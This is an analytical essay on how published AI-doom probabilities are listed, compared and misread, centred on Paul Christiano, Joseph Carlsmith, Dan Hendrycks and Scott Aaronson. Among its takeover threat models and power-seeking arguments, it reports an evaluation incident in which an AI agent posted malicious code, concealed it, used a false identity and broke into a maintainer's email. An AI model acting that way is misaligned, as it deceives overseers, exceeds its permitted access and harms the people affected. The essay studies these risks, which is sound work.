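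The note on Geoffrey Hinton's entry has had three versions. The first described the chance of extinction within 30 years if AI is unregulated, and the second described AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, with no mention of regulation. Since November 2024 the note has said that he "recently" called good outcomes for humanity "kinda 50-50", having earlier mentioned 10%. The word "recently" was still there in May 2026. The new figure and the old one are for different events, because an outcome can be bad for humanity without being extinction.

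Wikipedia's table changed more often. These are some of its entries in five versions:

| Person | May 2025 | June 2025 | August 2025 | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | 10–30% | 10–30% | 10–30% | 10–20% |
| Sam Altman | not listed | >50% | not listed | >0% | >0% |
| Holden Karnofsky | not listed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10–90% |
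| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to >50% | >50% | 10–20%; >50% | 10–20%; >50% | 10–20%; >50% |
| Vitalik Buterin | 10% | 10% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, writer on AI | 60% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |

Most of these changes don't reflect a change in anyone's opinion. Musk's upper limit rose from 20% to 30% while the cited article stayed the same. The "over 50%" for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came from his 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", which CNN quoted the following year. Editors soon removed that figure and later listed him again with one based on an October 2025 interview. A reader who saw only the June 2025 and March 2026 versions would think Altman had gone from expecting catastrophe to considering it barely possible.

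In May 2025, Hinton's cell combined statements from 2023 and 2024. It then showed only the higher figure, and from August it separated his independent impression from his all-things-considered figure, which was an improvement. But a footnote saying that his estimate assumed weak regulation and a 30-year period disappeared between the May and June versions, and the table now doesn't show whether either figure has a deadline.

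Buterin's and Mowshowitz's new figures follow new statements, both from the second half of 2025. Buterin's 12%, however, is consistent with his earlier post, which put his p(doom) at "around 0.1".

In June 2025, Wikipedia's table listed 0% for Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. In August, editors added a note that he doesn't regard human extinction as necessarily bad. If the note is right, his 0% mostly reflects what he counts as a catastrophe, and he might still think extinction quite likely. By March 2026, the table no longer included him.

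### Who gets onto a list

To appear on a list, a person usually has to be asked for a number and give one. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that he was optimistic but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". He gave no percentage and isn't in Wikipedia's table. The table does include Fridman, who said in the same conversation that his own figure was about 10%. It also includes Kevin Roose, who wrote the New York Times article that editors cite for Khan and Emmett Shear.

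Some people who decline to give a number are listed anyway. When Fortune (2026) asked Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, how likely she thought human extinction from AI was, she answered, "It's not zero." Wikipedia's editors have recorded similar answers from Altman and from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as ">0%", which rules out almost nothing. Altman also said the risk is "big enough to take seriously", but his entry looks like a very low estimate next to Andreessen's 0%.

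The entries also depend on who asks for the estimates. Shapira asks guests for theirs on his podcast, Doom Debates, and at least four of the 39 entries in December 2026 came from the show: those for Buterin, the researchers Andrew Critch and David Duvenaud, and the streamer known as Destiny. These guests were willing to discuss doom at length with a host who is very worried about it. The table doesn't include every guest who gave an estimate. It omits the economist Noah Smith, who announced a tenfold rise in his on the show, in Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*.

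Striking numbers get attention. In March 2024, Yampolskiy posted on X that his estimate was 99.999999% and linked to PauseAI's list. He wasn't in the drafts from around that time, but he was in later ones, and in April TechRadar based a headline on his figure. Wikipedia's editors now give him a range from 99.9% to 99.999999%. The two ends are 11.5 apart in log-odds, more than four times the distance from 20% to 80%, and it is hard to believe that anyone's evidence about the future could distinguish them. In March 2026, Wikipedia's table listed −60% to −50% for the writer Roko Mijic, who had joked that his p(doom) was negative.

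The same person can also appear more or less worried depending on what a compiler wants to illustrate. Hinton, for example, has given both a personal estimate of more than 50% and an estimate of 10–20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page by the campaign for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the higher figure, while Scribner's explainer gives the lower one.

These pressures can raise or lower the listed estimates. Campaigners and worried podcast hosts probably bring in more high figures, but a famous investor's estimate of zero is quotable too. The lists are most likely to miss people with moderate or vague opinions and people who think the question is too poorly defined to answer.

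### Using the lists

The lists are a good starting point for finding sources because they link to interviews, posts and articles that would take weeks to find separately, but they are poorly suited to identifying trends.

Of the 39 entries in Wikipedia's December 2026 table, nine had no date and only five had a date in 2026. All five were for people who hadn't been in the table in March, and four were dated between 8 September and 27 October, just after Coxon's resignation made p(doom) a news story. A graph of the entries by date would therefore show when the press was interested in p(doom) and whom it asked.

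Following only the people who stay in the table doesn't solve this. All 21 people listed in May 2025 were still there in December 2026, and 17 had essentially the same figure. This doesn't show that their opinions stayed the same for those 19 months, because an entry changes when a volunteer notices a new statement, and volunteers miss many of them. LeCun's entry still has the asteroid comparison from 2024, although Scribner reports that he told Axios in September 2026 that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That is a much looser limit, because a nuclear holocaust is far more likely than a civilisation-ending asteroid. He may not have changed his mind, but the table doesn't show readers the newer statement.

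Compilers can also hide a revision by combining two statements into a range. If somebody says 10% one year and 50% the next, an entry of "10–50%" looks like a single uncertain estimate and doesn't show whether the number rose or fell. Hinton's entry as of May 2025 was made this way, and Yampolskiy's current entry is too.

Readers can check these estimates by following each link to the person's own words. For example, Wikipedia's table lists a single 50% for Christiano, with the date of a May 2023 newspaper article, but its footnote leads to his own post from the week before, which gives separate probabilities.

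## Paul Christiano's figures from 2023 to 2026

Paul Christiano has published a better-specified set of probabilities than any other prominent person, and Wikipedia's 50% figure for him is only one part of it. He usually says which event he means, by when, and what he is assuming. Even so, it takes some care to work out how his opinion has changed.

Christiano founded and still runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. According to his biography in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026), he was an early researcher at OpenAI, where he developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He was later technical director of the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee.

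### The 2023 breakdown

In April 2023, Christiano posted a list of probabilities on LessWrong because people had misinterpreted a few numbers he mentioned on a podcast. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces the full list, which has three totals and the parts that make them up. In the list, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Total | Parts |
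|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that those AIs go on to build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% some other way, such as a permanent dystopia |

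The totals overlap, so they can't be added together. Separating the outcomes gives 11% for a takeover that kills most people, 11% for a takeover that most people survive, 9% for mass death without a takeover, 15% for some other permanent failure, and 54% for none of these. The first four add up to 46%, and more than half of that comes from outcomes without a takeover.

None of the totals is a probability of extinction. Christiano explained in the comments that "most humans" meant more than half. He thought many people could survive a takeover, mainly because AI systems might care about humans a little. He also admitted that he had been somewhat imprecise in using the same 9% for both most people dying and extinction.

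He advised readers not to defer to any of the figures on his list, even the 15%, which was the only one that had much to do with his job. He said they should treat the percentages as having half a significant figure, and that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The gap between 33% and 66% is 1.37 in log-odds, so even a fairly large difference between two of his answers may mean nothing.

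His totals accounted for the efforts he expected people to make to prevent a catastrophe. When a commenter asked about a world without such efforts, he guessed that the chance of human-built AI taking over would be about 50%, instead of 15%. He doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption, but this is the closest of his 2023 figures to one of his 2026 statements.

### How 50% became his number

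Christiano's first widely repeated figure was 10–20%. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed it in March 2023, in a discussion of human extinction.

The 50% comes from an interview with the technology podcast Bankless in late April. Christiano said there was maybe a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with "many, most humans dead", and that the overall chance of doom might get up to "50-50" shortly after AI reached human level. These answers are close to the figures in the breakdown, 11% for a takeover that kills most people and 46% for an irreversibly damaged future.

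Bove (2023) quoted both of Christiano's answers, 10 to 20% and 50%, and put the lower one in the headline, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*. PauseAI and Wikipedia later listed only the 50% figure for Christiano.

Christiano's 50% figure assumes that human-level AI already exists, and much of it covers cases where people ruin the future themselves. Reading it as his probability of extinction greatly overstates his view, because he gave only 20% for the death of most humans within ten years of powerful AI.

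### The September statement

On 9 September 2026, Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was now a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In a footnote, he gave an all-things-considered figure of "4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years". He added that he used these numbers to express his subjective beliefs and roughly how big he thought the problem was, and that he didn't have a model that produced precise or stable estimates.

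Because he gave two deadlines at once, readers can work out how he expects the danger to develop. If the yearly risk stayed at 4%, the risk over three years would be

1 − 0.96³ = 11.5%

His 15% is higher, so the yearly risk has to rise. About 5.9% in each of the second and third years would be enough:

1 − 0.96 × 0.941² = 15%

This is a fairly gentle rise, and some of it may be due to rounding. If he had said 5% for the first year, a constant annual risk would have given 14.3% over three years, which he might have rounded to 15%.

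The gentle slope fits Christiano's uncertainty about timing. He wrote that full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. Someone sure it would take two years would put almost all of the risk after the first year, whereas he spreads it out.

### The November statements

Two months later, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. The first was on Monday 9 November, although Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, dates it to the Tuesday.

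Wells (2026) quotes the opening in *Driverless*. Christiano began with what he called the most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, as humans are today, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after such a takeover.

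Christiano found the risk hard to estimate, but put it at "something like a coin flip" over the three years if AI development continued as fast as possible. He hoped the real probability was lower, because governments might force companies to slow down.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, correctly quotes the assumption about the fastest development but shortens the period for the roughly 50% chance from three years to "the next year or so". Wells and EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) both give three years, and the EconoTimes article also includes the assumption.

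Wilkins also quotes Christiano as saying there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI misalignment would stop people from going about life normally, whether because they were dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage. This covers much more than a takeover, since it could include a severe accident that AI systems caused and humans then contained. The figure may be unreliable, because it isn't in the reports by Gibbs or EconoTimes, and Wilkins got the period of the coin flip wrong. The AI Safety Foundation's published recordings of all three lectures are more authoritative than any of these articles.

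Christiano gave the last of the November figures as a private citizen, in a podcast interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He said the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He thought it would be "significantly more than a 10% risk" if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them significantly. He also saw maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything) within a year if nobody slowed down.

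These answers are consistent. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within the year, and half of such arrivals lead to a takeover by the end of that year, the risk without a slowdown is about 17%. The 50% is an illustration, but Patel reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. His overall figure can be lower because he gives some weight to developers slowing down.

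### Did he revise his estimate between September and November?

The title of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turns Christiano's comparison into a number. Anyone who compares that number with the 4% from September will conclude that his estimate more than doubled in ten weeks.

His statements don't show this. On the log-odds scale, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3.2%, so his 4% was already nearer to 10% (0.98 away) than to 1% (1.42 away). In percentage points 4% is nearer to 1%, but someone who offers 1% and 10% as the alternatives is probably thinking in factors of ten. He could have believed 4% on both dates and answered honestly both times.

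The one-year period he was estimating also began two months later. If the yearly risk rises as his September figures imply, that shift alone would raise a 4% estimate to about 4.3%. Even a real change to 10% would be smaller than the day-to-day variation he described in 2023.

The coin flip is better evidence of a rise. In September he gave 15% for losing control within three years, and in November about 50% for a takeover within three years if companies build AI as fast as they can. Both can be true if he thinks the fastest path is unlikely. Suppose every slower path were perfectly safe. His 15% would then imply a 30% chance of the fastest one:

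0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 0% = 15%

But he told the Toronto audience that the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even if governments intervened. If the slower paths carried a 10% risk, an overall figure of 15% would allow only a one-in-eight chance of the fastest path. He may have thought the chance was that small, since he was describing an extreme case in which developers take the quickest and easiest route, but it seems low for someone so worried about the current race. His overall three-year figure had therefore probably risen above 15% by November. He didn't give a new one, so the size of any increase is unknown.

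### Why the 2023 figures can't be subtracted

A person looking for a trend could find almost any trend in these statements:

| Date | Event | Period | Assumption | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover | No deadline | Realistic efforts to prevent it | 22% |
| April 2023 | Most humans die | Ten years from powerful AI | Realistic efforts to prevent it | 20% |
| April 2023 | Future irreversibly damaged | Ten years from powerful AI | Realistic efforts to prevent it | 46% |
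| 9 September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | One year | None stated | 4% |
| 9 September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | None stated | 15% |
| November 2026, lectures | AI takeover | Three years | AI built as fast as possible | About 50% |
| November 2026, lectures (Wilkins only) | Normal life stops for any of several reasons | One year | None stated | Maybe 20% |
| 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
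| 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Developers go full speed ahead | Significantly over 10% |

Three comparisons between Christiano's figures are misleading. Going from 22% to 15% makes him look slightly calmer than he was in 2023, and going from 46% to 4% makes him look as if he has almost stopped worrying, but both compare a figure with a short deadline to one with a much longer or open-ended deadline. Going from 22% to 50% makes him look far more alarmed, but the 50% figure adds an assumption about speed.

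The figures are hard to compare mainly because they cover different periods. In 2023 Christiano counted ten years from whenever somebody built powerful AI, so those probabilities would have been the same whether he expected it in 2030 or 2060. In 2026 he counted from the day he was speaking. Converting one kind of figure into the other would require knowing when he expected powerful AI in 2023, which the breakdown doesn't include.

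In September 2026, the probability Christiano gave to humans ever losing control to AI must have been at least 15%, his figure for the next three years alone. That is compatible with his 22% from 2023. If his probability of eventual takeover was still 22%, and he meant much the same thing by takeover and loss of control, then about two-thirds of the total risk (15/22) fell in those three years.

### What Christiano says changed

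Most of his reasons concern speed. In the September statement, Christiano wrote that once AI systems can do all of AI research, every improvement in training methods produces more and better automated researchers, which can then find the next improvement. Shortages of computing power and diminishing returns would slow this feedback. He thought the evidence was very uncertain but suggested that the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both.

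If so, he wrote, algorithms could improve more within six months of full automation than they had in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He expected that to result in superintelligence. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, but his own forecast was much less definite.

By November Christiano had more evidence that progress was fast. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. Mathematics takes sustained and original reasoning, which AI research also needs, though it is very different from overthrowing a government.

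Recent public incidents made Christiano more worried about what AI systems might do. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and researchers had long thought that this might lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide the evidence. He wrote that the incidents suggested this was more than a theoretical possibility.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts one that he described in Toronto. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and posed as a user of the product, under a second identity, to argue that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. This is good evidence that an agent will deceive people to finish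 a task, but weaker evidence that one would try to take over the world.

His other concern is security, which affects whether companies could slow down if they wanted to. He told Patel that if a developer delayed releasing very powerful AI systems, the systems or the methods for building them might well leak or be stolen. According to Constantin, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. He wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they had fixed this, which he thought would take at least months and possibly six to twelve. He acknowledged that few people share this view.

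Weak security raises Christiano's overall estimate by making a slowdown, the safer scenario, harder to achieve. It needn't make a takeover more likely in either a world that slows down or one that races ahead.

### A nearer date or a higher probability

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Christiano said the situation had gone from a hypothetical risk at some point in the future to "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing.

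Expecting the danger sooner could explain most of his new figures. Someone might always have put the overall chance of takeover at 22%. If in 2023 they expected the danger in the 2040s, they would have put the chance of takeover within three years close to zero. If they now expected most of the danger before 2030, they could put that chance at 15% without changing their overall estimate.

Christiano also seems to think a takeover is more likely, once the technology exists, than he did in 2023. That year he wrote that he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be, and that he hadn't been persuaded it was a very strong default. In September 2026 he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and "expect" normally means a probability above 50%.

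The coin flip also suggests that his estimate rose. His 2023 guess of 50%, for a world that made no effort to prevent a takeover, had no deadline. The coin flip is a 50% chance within three years, and superintelligence might take longer than that to arrive. If he gave it an 80% chance of arriving in that time on the fastest path, and all the danger came from superintelligence, the risk once it arrived would be 50/80, or about 63%. The assumptions in 2023 and 2026 aren't identical, so this comparison can't show how large any increase was.

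His most quoted line is harder to interpret. He told the Toronto audience that for most people in the room "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". Suppose that, without AI, a quarter of them would die of cancer, which is roughly the Canadian share. If AI kills a proportion p of them first, cancer kills a quarter of the rest, so AI is the likelier cause only if

p > 0.25 × (1 − p)

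which means that p must be above 20%. In 2023 he gave 11% for a takeover that kills most people, so if he meant the line literally and was talking only about takeovers, his estimate of that danger had nearly doubled. If he was also counting deaths in wars that AI makes more destructive, his 2023 total was already 20%, and he could have said almost the same thing then.

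## Safety researchers and scientists whose figures rose

Paul Christiano's overall probability has probably risen, but he changed the question too often for anyone to say by how much. Most other researchers with rising figures are harder to interpret, because they defined their probabilities less carefully than he did. Six people have given a lower figure and then a higher one:

| Person | Earlier figure | Later figure | Same event and period? | Change in log-odds |
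|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Carlsmith, philosopher | About 5% (April 2021) | Over 10% (May 2022) | Yes | At least 0.75 |
| Dan Hendrycks | About 20% (2021, as he recalled it in 2023) | Over 80% (July 2023) | Probably, but he defined neither | At least 2.77 |
| Katja Grace, AI researcher | 7% (2022) | 19% (2023) | No | Not comparable |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | About 2% (March 2023) | 5–50% (October 2026) | No | Not comparable |
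| Andrew Critch | 80% (2023) | 85% (November 2024) | Unclear | 0.35 if so |
| Vitalik Buterin | About 10% (by March 2024) | 12% (August 2025) | Unclear | 0.20 if so |

Only Carlsmith clearly answered the same question twice. Zvi Mowshowitz and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have also raised their figures, mainly for political reasons.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy from 2019 to 2025, where he investigated how much danger advanced AI poses. He started from the idea that a capable AI system with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the probability that such power-seeking would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

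He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would allow them to do. He divided the argument that such systems would lead to a catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

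| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
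| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises lower the total most. On the third, Carlsmith thought training power-seeking out of a system might not be very hard, and he expected ordinary testing to catch many problems unless the systems were actively deceiving people. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of humanity losing control of its future. Governments and companies would have strong reasons to respond before that happened.

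Adding premises to a chain like this tends to bias the result downward, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, which came to 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%. This is a fairly weak check because, as he admitted, he chose the three numbers after getting used to thinking about the six. He also said that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, and that he would probably add a percentage point or two for that.

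He acknowledged that the result was unstable. Using low or high values for every premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had in mind. He also worried that his social circle might have biased him, since most of the people he discussed AI risk with were friends and colleagues who already cared about it. He could correct for this only vaguely.

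In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The event and the deadline stayed the same, so the increase in log-odds is at least 0.75. The new figure is above his old range of 1% to 10%, which makes it harder to dismiss as a change of mood.

Carlsmith's increase from 5% to over 10% was small compared with the disagreement between researchers. *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a list by the research group AI Impacts, includes a 2021 answer of 77% to Carlsmith's question from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In log-odds, Soares's 77% was 4.15 away from Carlsmith's 5%, more than five times the smallest change that would take Carlsmith from 5% to over 10%.

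### Why Carlsmith doubled his estimate

Carlsmith explained the increase in a 2023 essay about how people's beliefs about AI should change over time. In the report, he had given the dangerous kind of system a 65% chance of being feasible by 2070 and put the overall risk of catastrophe at 5%. Fairly soon after publishing it, he noticed that these numbers implied he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe even if people did build such a system. He didn't expect to feel nearly that calm when faced with machines that were better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion.

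Advanced AI arriving sooner can't explain the whole increase under his own model. If he had become certain of the first premise and left the others unchanged, the model would have given only 7.9%. To get above 10%, he had to assign a higher probability to at least one of the later premises, which concern how dangerous the systems would be, or count catastrophes that the model leaves out.

By his account, the revision was mostly a correction. He said the year after the report might have brought enough bad news to justify doubling his estimate, but he thought it quite possible that he had simply been wrong in 2021. If so, the rise from 5% to over 10% is not evidence that AI became twice as dangerous in a year.

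He thought part of the problem was that he had trusted his gut too much. For years he had found the arguments for AI risk convincing without feeling afraid, and he had taken this calm as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. Then he tried the latest language models. He already believed that such models would improve quickly, so they shouldn't have taught him much, but they still surprised him at a gut level. He concluded that his gut feelings hadn't reflected things he already knew.

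He compared this to young men who sign up for a war. If asked beforehand, they might have said that the trenches would be horrible and that some of their friends would die. They would have been right, but many would still have been shocked because they had never really pictured it.

Gut feelings can also be too strong. Someone with a phobia of flying may feel certain once on board that the plane will crash, but this is no reason to raise their estimate of the risk while still at home. Carlsmith accepted this and called it a matter of judgement. He chose to trust his future self, who will have seen far more of the technology. That seems reasonable if his future fear would depend on what the systems can do, but much less so if any machine that talks like a person would frighten him.

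### Predictable changes of mind

Carlsmith also explains in his essay when a person can reasonably expect to become more worried. New evidence might raise or lower their credence, but the average of their possible future credences, weighted by likelihood, should equal their current credence. If that average were higher, they would already have a reason to be more worried.

This doesn't mean that the direction of the change has to be unpredictable. In Carlsmith's example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, a future model when he was writing, will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their probability today should be

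0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

They see an 80% chance that the model's release will raise their estimate by 8 percentage points and a 20% chance that it will lower it by 32, so their average expected change is zero.

The mistake Carlsmith warns against is to answer from a distance and then panic up close. Suppose the same person guesses today that a scary GPT-6 would bring them only to 20%, which makes their current figure 18%. They would then happily agree to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary, where the ticket pays $100 in the event of doom, because they expect to value it at $20. When the day comes, they are at 50% and have to sell something they now think is worth $50. (Collecting the winnings is, as usual, somebody else's problem.)

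The same reasoning limits how likely a large increase can be. Someone at 5% who thinks there is a 60% chance that they will later be at 10% or more should already be above 5%, because their average future credence would be at least 6% even if they fell to zero in every other case. In general, a person should think there is at most a 1 in x chance that their credence will ever become x times as large. The same limit applies to the probability of avoiding catastrophe, so someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever come down to 99%.

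In 2021, then, Carlsmith should have thought it no more than 50% likely that his estimate would ever double. It did double, but that doesn't prove he had made a mistake, since events with a 50% chance often happen.

People can reasonably expect their own estimates to rise modestly. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example he credits to Katja Grace. Passengers on a river boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them, so their estimated risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so one mile ahead. They should expect to see no sign, which would raise their estimate to 10%, although they would still expect to survive.

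Many people think advanced AI will probably arrive and will probably be fine, so their p(doom) should rise gradually as it gets closer and fall once the danger has passed. But the increase has a limit. On Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, seeing the technology arrive on schedule could have raised his estimate from 5.1% to at most 7.9%. Any further increase had to come from bad news about the technology itself or from an error in the original estimate.

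Day-to-day swings are harder to justify. Someone whose estimate is 1% should see at most a 10% chance of it ever reaching 10%, so a person whose estimate regularly moves between the two isn't following the rules of probability. Carlsmith doubted that those rules describe such cases well. He preferred Grace's suggestion that people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part they are thinking about.

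However, the averaging rule is a poor way to judge a whole group. The researchers were all watching the same technology, so one real surprise could have raised all their estimates within a few years, even though the shared rise may look suspiciously predictable. Anyone who selects people whose figures rose will also find that they all moved in the same direction.

### Carlsmith's later statement

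Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to join Anthropic and help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In a post about the move, he wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic were building had a "significant (read: double-digit)" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He added that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than he thought was typical at Anthropic.

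"Double-digit" covers everything from 10% to 99%, and he gave no deadline, so his opinion may not have changed since 2022. His explanation is better evidence of a change than his number. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find for building superintelligence safely, and he wrote that this work had made him more pessimistic.

The plan was to hope for enough luck to control superintelligence without first making big advances in understanding it, or else to rely on less capable AI systems to do a huge amount of alignment research in a short time. People would struggle to check that research, and the systems might be trying to undermine it. Researchers also couldn't learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most, because the first one could leave no chance to try again. Carlsmith thought this plan might be enough, but that nobody should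 bet everyone's life on it.

He gave a different kind of reason for his first revision, in 2022, when he had mainly noticed that his old numbers were inconsistent. By 2025 he had examined the best solution he knew of and found it weaker than he had hoped. That is closer to receiving new evidence, even though he reached the conclusion by thinking.

### Hendrycks's rise from 20% to over 80%

Dan Hendrycks has reported a much larger change than Carlsmith did. The campaign page for *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him as saying in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, but that "Two years ago it was ~20%." His odds therefore grew at least sixteenfold, a change of at least 2.77 in log-odds. Four independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't, would produce a sixteenfold increase.

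He gave both numbers together, so he presumably meant the same thing by p(doom) each time. This makes them easier to compare than most pairs of figures from separate interviews. But he didn't say whether he meant extinction or something broader, or by what date.

He also gave the earlier figure from memory. People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, so his estimate may have been below 20% in 2021. He might equally have rounded the number to make the contrast clearer. A written estimate from 2021 would be much better evidence.

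In that remark, Hendrycks gave no reason for the change. He may have come to expect advanced AI much sooner, but this could explain the whole change only under fairly extreme assumptions. If he had a fixed deadline in mind and always put the risk at 80% if advanced AI arrived by then, his overall figure of 20% in 2021 implies that he gave it only a 25% chance of arriving in time. He would then have had to become practically certain of its arrival within two years. If he started with a higher chance than 25%, he must also have come to think that the technology was more dangerous.

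Hendrycks's move from 20% to 80% is surprising but not absurd by Carlsmith's rule. In 2021, he should have given himself at most a one-in-four chance of ever reaching 80%. A move from 1% to 80% would have been much harder to justify, because the chance of ever reaching 80% would have been at most 1 in 80.

Compilers were still quoting the 2023 remark in late 2026. It shows that he changed his mind dramatically before most of the public had heard of p(doom), but it doesn't help much in judging whether the three years of AI progress since then have affected his view.

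### Aaronson's wider definition

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave a figure of about 2% in March 2023 and 5–50% in an interview in October 2026. These figures may overstate how much more worried he became. If the upper end of the range were his new estimate, the rise would be 3.89 in log-odds, larger than the smallest rise that fits Hendrycks's figures.

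The 2% figure started as a misunderstanding. Aaronson had written on his blog that he might accept a risk of existential catastrophe as high as 2% in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took this as his estimate of the danger from AI. When Mowshowitz asked him why he thought the danger was only 2%, Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that his answer depended crucially on how people phrased the question.

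Aaronson then gave a probability of about 2% to a narrow event, in which the race to build generative AI plays "a central causal role" in human extinction. He thought the race was at least about as likely to play a central role in saving humanity. He was working at OpenAI that year on ways to make its products safer.

In the same post, he said that even before AI, he had put the probability of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. He expected AI to be involved somehow in any such catastrophe because it would be part of everything people did, and he imagined the survivors still arguing about how much AI was to blame.

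In 2023, Aaronson gave a low probability for a narrowly defined event. He already thought a more broadly defined event was much more likely, but he didn't put a number on it. If he thought there was a 30% chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind, he could have answered "2–30%, depending on the definition" then.

In 2026 he gave 5–50% "depending on the definition of doom", and he was counting all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. These include a war between governments that use AI badly, which wouldn't obviously have counted towards his 2% in 2023.

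Aaronson's apparent change from 2% to 50% is 3.89 on the log-odds scale. About three-quarters of that (2.94) is the difference between 5% and 50%, which by his own account comes from what the word "doom" covers. The remaining 0.95 is the difference between 2% and 5%.

The remaining gap might be a real increase, by a factor of two and a half if his 5% was for the same narrow event as in 2023. But "a causal role" is easier to meet than "a central causal role", so even his lowest figure in 2026 may be for a somewhat wider event. His highest figure doesn't help either, because nobody knows what number he would have given for the wide event in 2023.

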